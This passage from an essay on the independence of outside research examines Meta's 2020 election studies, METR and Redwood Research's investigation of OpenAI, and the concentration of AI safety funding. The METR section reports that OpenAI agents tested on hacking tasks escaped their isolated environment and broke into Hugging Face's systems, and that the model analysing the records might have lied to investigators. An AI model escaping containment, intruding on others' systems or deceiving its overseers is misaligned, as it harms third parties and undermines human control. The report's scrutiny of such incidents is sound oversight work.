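Meta also published its own interpretation of the papers once they were out. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that its platforms alone do little to cause polarisation or change political attitudes. Some of the academics disagreed with that interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press, and so did *Science*. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but it waited when Tucker and Stroud objected. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintained that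 the outside researchers had full independence throughout. The observer mostly agreed that the company had kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's normal feed, in which an algorithm chooses the posts, with a chronological feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the normal feed. A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed around the election, partly to reduce false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess's paper hadn't reported them. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of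 news views fell by about 24% after the election.

The fall began on 3 November and covered the last 50 days of the 90-day experiment. If the changes caused the whole 24% fall and didn't affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been roughly 32% instead of 40.9%, so they would explain part of the result but not most of it. The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and outsiders don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

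Guess and his colleagues had partly answered this objection in their original paper by warning that another system for ranking posts might have produced different results. The random assignment was also sound, so their comparison still describes what the two groups of users saw that autumn, but it is a poorer guide to what Facebook shows people in an ordinary month. Guess's team had registered its plans in advance, which stops researchers from changing a study to suit the results, but nobody had required Meta to register changes to its feed.

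There is no sign that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and protecting an election is a good reason to make them. But a company that runs the system under study can alter the results without contacting the researchers or even thinking about them. AI safety researchers face the same risk when they test a closed model through its developer's service, because the developer can update the model or its filters during the study. They could ask for a fixed version of the model, or at least a dated list of changes.

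The partnership was also slow. Its first papers came out nearly three years after the election, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) were still publishing results in May 2025. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger (2025) argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. AI models change at least as quickly. Munger argues that regulators should instead make companies measure and disclose their own effects.

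Michael Wagner thought that the academics could not have written several of the papers without Meta's cooperation. Their critics, Bagchi and colleagues, received no money from Meta and didn't let the company review their paper, but they relied on a dataset that Meta shared with researchers and hadn't updated since 2022. Meta arranged no similar partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press.

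### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the agents' behaviour. Redwood, a nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers.

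Three people conducted the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was working under contract to METR. Redwood published the same report on its own site under the same title (2026). Both organisations put their names to the findings, but there was only one investigation, so the two publications do not corroborate each other.

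METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also takes no funding from AI companies for other work, and its website states that it refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. It can afford this because other donors support it. In August 2026, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

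METR accepts free use of companies' models. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits in six days, eight times the largest grant of Tinker credits. They used the credits to read OpenAI's own records, so METR gained little from them outside the investigation. But using OpenAI's models meant that much of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

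OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and gave the team about 285 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Because the team complained in early drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, and eventually supplied about 1,300 records in total. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the team's questions in some depth. The team was never able to search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated before the investigation that a full inquiry into such an incident might take weeks or months.

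OpenAI had a large say in what the team investigated. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Answers to those questions would probably be more useful for preventing another attack. OpenAI could reasonably want a narrow first inquiry while its own was still under way, but it wasn't a neutral judge of what the inquiry should cover.

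OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 and made them paraphrase others. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

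The team had one good defence against these powers. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no undisclosed removals that were important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important finding, the team could have changed that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. This protects readers only against the removal of things the investigators had seen, not against the loss of evidence outside the agreed dates.

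METR needs good relationships with AI companies. In a footnote to the report, the investigators wrote that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. This affected their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated over redactions, though they stood by their main claims.

The pressure on METR came from needing OpenAI to invite it back, not from money. METR has evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with them since 2023, and its current programme of company risk assessments depends on their agreement, which a policy on donations can't change.

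The investigators did not necessarily go easy on OpenAI. They published findings that embarrassed the company, listed what it had put out of scope, and described how their own judgement might have been affected. Some readers still objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling its scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the work a third-party assessment and said the investigators would publish an independent report. Forlini's (2026) news story, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also used the word "independent". The word is fair if it refers to money and to who wrote the conclusions, but misleading if readers think it means the investigators could look wherever they liked.

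### The outside evaluators that companies have promised

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A limited search found no published terms on who would pay these evaluators or whether a company could edit or delay what they publish. Until the companies settle both points, nobody can tell whether the evaluators will have more freedom than METR's team had in August.

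METR obtained better publication terms earlier in 2026, when it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Such terms may be easier to get for a report on several companies, because no single company has to accept all the criticism. For embedded evaluators, the companies could at least list the permitted reasons for a redaction, set a deadline for requesting one, and let the evaluators say publicly when they disagree.

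From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will presumably pay for these audits, and unless the rules prevent it, they can choose a more lenient auditor the following year. Still, the auditors will have a legal basis for their work, whereas METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

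Evaluators who refuse AI companies' money depend on large donations to help them match the salaries those companies pay. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that METR needs donations partly because judging companies' safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work at those companies, so METR has to compete with the companies for staff.

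## Who pays for the field, and what the donors own

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. By comparison, the Alignment Project's first round was about $36 million.

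Another new source of large grants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI's risks. The programme covers AI model safety, defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, and AI's effects on young people. If each of the four areas got an equal share, model safety would get about $33 million.

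The Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but Zaremba gave no dates and no split between the two. He promised to publish the resilience grants soon. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his post as the programme's latest news. The Foundation has been more specific about its health grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced at least $125 million for scientific datasets.

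### Adding up the money

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Newest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropy | Over $1B expected in 2026 | Technical research, security and field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | Philanthropy based on OpenAI shares | Over $130M, not yet final | Four areas, including model safety |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropy | £27M, announced in February 2026 | Alignment research |
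| AI Safety Fund | Companies and philanthropy | Over $5M, announced in December 2025 | Eleven grants |

Adding these rows would not give a total for the field, because they cover different subjects and Coefficient Giving counts the whole of a multi-year commitment at once. For example, its staff recently recommended giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years.

Estimates of AI safety funding depend heavily on how the field is defined, even for one funder in one year. A count based on public grant databases put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million, while the organisation now reports $168 million. The lower figure covers research on the most severe risks from advanced AI, and it may miss grants that the funder hadn't yet published.

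That count is now history, but a limited search found no later one that covers every type of funder. It includes some estimates.

| Source | AI safety grants in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6M | 57% |
| Other philanthropy and small sources | $24.7M | 22% |
| AI company programmes | $12.9M | 12% |
| NSF | $10M | 9% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share *s*, adding up the squares, and dividing one by the total:

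*N* = 1 / Σ*s*²

*N* is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration as the actual funding. The 2024 count lists nine sources, but its *N* is only about 2.8. If Open Philanthropy's total is set to $168 million and the others stay the same, *N* falls to 1.6. This figure somewhat overstates the concentration, because a broader definition of safety would probably raise the other funders' totals too.

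The 2024 count leaves out most government spending. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That is more than the count's worldwide total, though the money was for more than one year.

Company spending is harder to count because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety staff and computing. A rough estimate from 2023 put four companies' safety spending at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of their safety teams by typical pay and doubled the result to cover overheads. Adding $32 million to the 2024 count would raise the companies' share from 12% to 31%. The companies have grown so much since 2023 that the estimate is a poor guide to their spending in 2026.

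Some money also appears twice in these totals. Open Philanthropy's $5 million for NSF's safety programme is part of both its own giving and NSF's $20 million. The Long-Term Future Fund has received millions from Open Philanthropy and then granted them to researchers. Avoiding double counting would mean counting each dollar only when it reaches researchers, but few funders publish enough detail to do this.

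### Depending on one donor

Needing a grant renewed puts more pressure on a grantee when one donor funds most of its work, even if the grant agreement contains no restrictions. If one donor pays 80% of the salaries at a nonprofit with 50 staff, losing that donor would put 40 jobs at risk, and the director will know this when deciding what to publish.

Growth can make grantees more dependent on a single donor. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans, with more computing and higher salaries. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which already had a $36 million grant. The extra money should allow much more research, but few other donors could replace it. In the 2024 count, the second-largest fund gave $13.2 million to the whole field, which would cover less than five months of Redwood's recommended grant.

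Being able to apply to other donors protects a researcher less if all the donors think alike. Suppose three funders each have a 30% chance of liking an unusual proposal. If they judge it independently, the chance that at least one likes it is 66%. If they always agree, the chance is still 30%. The real figure for AI safety is probably in between. Hazell estimates that there are only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, and people move between funders. Jacob Trefethen, for example, left Coefficient Giving to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease.

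The same pressure can keep researchers from criticising a donor's priorities in public, especially if their colleagues' grants are at risk too. Nobody knows how often this happens in AI safety, because unwritten criticism leaves no record. An outside organisation could survey grantees anonymously to find out at least how many say they have held back.

### One large grant or several donors

A large enough grant can free researchers from worrying about renewal for years. Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, has received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety so far. It plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

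Those two conditions concern hiring and computing needs, not findings. Resolution also says it may "find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard", so a discouraging result would not mean it had failed at its task. The $108 million doesn't depend on either condition, though the announcement doesn't give the grant's other terms. Even with some ordinary reporting duties, Resolution would have far more security than a university whose funding the British government can end with six weeks' notice.

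Its grant was also confirmed quickly, six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve another grant, $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But funders publicise their fastest decisions, and neither example shows how long an unknown applicant waits.

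The case against such a grant is that one mistake can do a lot of damage. $160 million would pay for roughly 265 projects at the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000 each. Those projects could follow many different ideas about how alignment might work, and most would probably fail without doing much harm to the field. Resolution's leaders will choose a smaller set of ideas. If they favour a poor method, their output and hiring could make that method look better established than it should, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, which could reduce this problem if the grants go to people who disagree with its leaders.

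The grant also leaves the eventual decision on renewal to one donor, Coefficient Giving. Resolution has no other funder yet, though it wants to raise money from several sources later. In the meantime, Coefficient Giving could reduce the pressure by promising a year of funding to wind down if it decides not to renew. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute already gives biologists time to wind down when it stops funding them.

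FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, draws on a wider range of donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues that this range helps it stay independent, offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funding. It planned to expand its research team from 15 to more than 30. If five donors paid equally for 30 researchers, FAR.AI could lose one donor and still pay 24 researchers.

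FAR.AI hasn't said how much each donor gave. If one gave 80% and the others 5% each, *N* would be 1.5, and losing the main donor would be almost as bad as losing a sole funder. Two of the donors also share a backer. Jaan Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has also supported the AI Safety Fund, alongside the four AI companies.

Raising money from several donors also takes more proposals and reports, so a new organisation may move fastest if it starts with one donor and adds others before the first grant runs out.

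### Waiting for the share listings

Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees grow partly because it expects much more philanthropic money to arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, cited an estimate of about $40 billion a year in new American giving when he spoke to Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). The estimate comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be $37 billion a year.

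This money is for all causes. If one dollar in twenty went to AI safety, the field would get about $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Coefficient Giving's record with outside donors suggests that the share could be small. Those donors gave more than $300 million over two years to causes it recommended, mostly in global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

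Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Sam Altman had already postponed OpenAI's listing to 2027 and called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By 1 December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it sought in private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

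The money from Anthropic comes in three parts, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes.

| Source | Value | When it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74B at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | About $76B at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $112B at $83 a share | Up to a year after the listing, with some shares earlier |

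None of this money is set aside for AI safety. The founders haven't chosen recipients, and Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors suggest grants later and have no minimum yearly payout. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

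The values also change with the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price in October. A month later the same pledge was worth $112 billion. Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on its second day of trading, reducing the combined value of the first two rows by about $13.6 billion. That loss was more than 13 times Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for the year.

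### When a donor's shares fall

A donor can protect grantees from such swings by selling AI shares and buying other assets. If a fund holds 60% of its assets in AI shares and those shares fall by 80%, it loses 48% of its total value, assuming its other assets keep their value. A fund with 10% in AI shares would lose 8%.

The loss to new applicants would be larger. Suppose the fund started with $1 billion and gives away 10% of its assets each year. Before the crash it gives $100 million, of which $40 million is promised to existing grantees and $60 million is available for new projects. After the crash it has $520 million and gives $52 million. If it keeps its promises, only $12 million is left for new projects, a fall of 80%.

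AI safety researchers lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given roughly $30 million to AI safety projects that year, and some grantees had to return what they had received. A crash in AI share prices could do more widespread damage, because companies might cut their own safety teams at the same time, and some nonprofits, such as Epoch AI, also hold AI shares.

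Donors still have a reasonable argument for keeping some of their AI shares. If AI advances faster than investors expect, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when safety research is most urgent. If progress stalls, they will have less money but may also need less. The argument fails if a serious accident drives the shares down, because researchers would then need money to investigate it just as their donors became poorer. A fund could keep enough cash to cover its existing promises and emergencies, and invest only the rest in AI shares.

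### Whether the shares affect what donors support

A donor who owns AI shares could be reluctant to support research that would reduce the shares' value. Stan warns that outside scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on how highly investors value those companies. Even a donor with no wish to protect a particular firm could feel this reluctance, because a study that led to strict limits on training large models could reduce the money available for every other project the donor supports.

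Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation". Most of the money it has given came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to KSL. This removes their private financial motive, but they still have a charitable one, because the nonprofit will have more to give if Anthropic does well. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls it or whether it has kept the shares.

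The case for these donors is that they are much freer than the companies, because a foundation doesn't have to release a product or beat a competitor. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by grantmakers seeking donations for such work, argues that companies may play down serious risks and favour solutions that improve their own finances. It also argues that outside researchers can criticise the companies more easily, and that companies neglect subjects such as alignment theory. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution supports work on alignment theory.

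Coefficient Giving has also paid for scrutiny that embarrassed an AI company. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's agents, and the report was critical. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so this is a weak test of whether a stake in Anthropic affects Coefficient Giving's choices. A better test would be whether it keeps funding a group that publishes equally damaging findings about Anthropic.

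Money from the companies' own charitable arms deserves more caution. Anthropic wholly owns its Public Benefit Fund, so grants from it are closer to an industry partnership than to independent philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but it controls OpenAI and its wealth depends on the company's shares. Employees who give away their own shares, however, can choose causes without the company's approval, and some may want to support its critics.

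AI company employees may also become safety grantees. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations, and it thinks many of them now work at leading AI companies. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Such founders know how the companies work and can start quickly, but some will own shares in a former employer that they can't sell until 2027. If they plan to test that employer's models, Coefficient Giving could require them to publish their holdings and let someone without shares make the final decision on the results.
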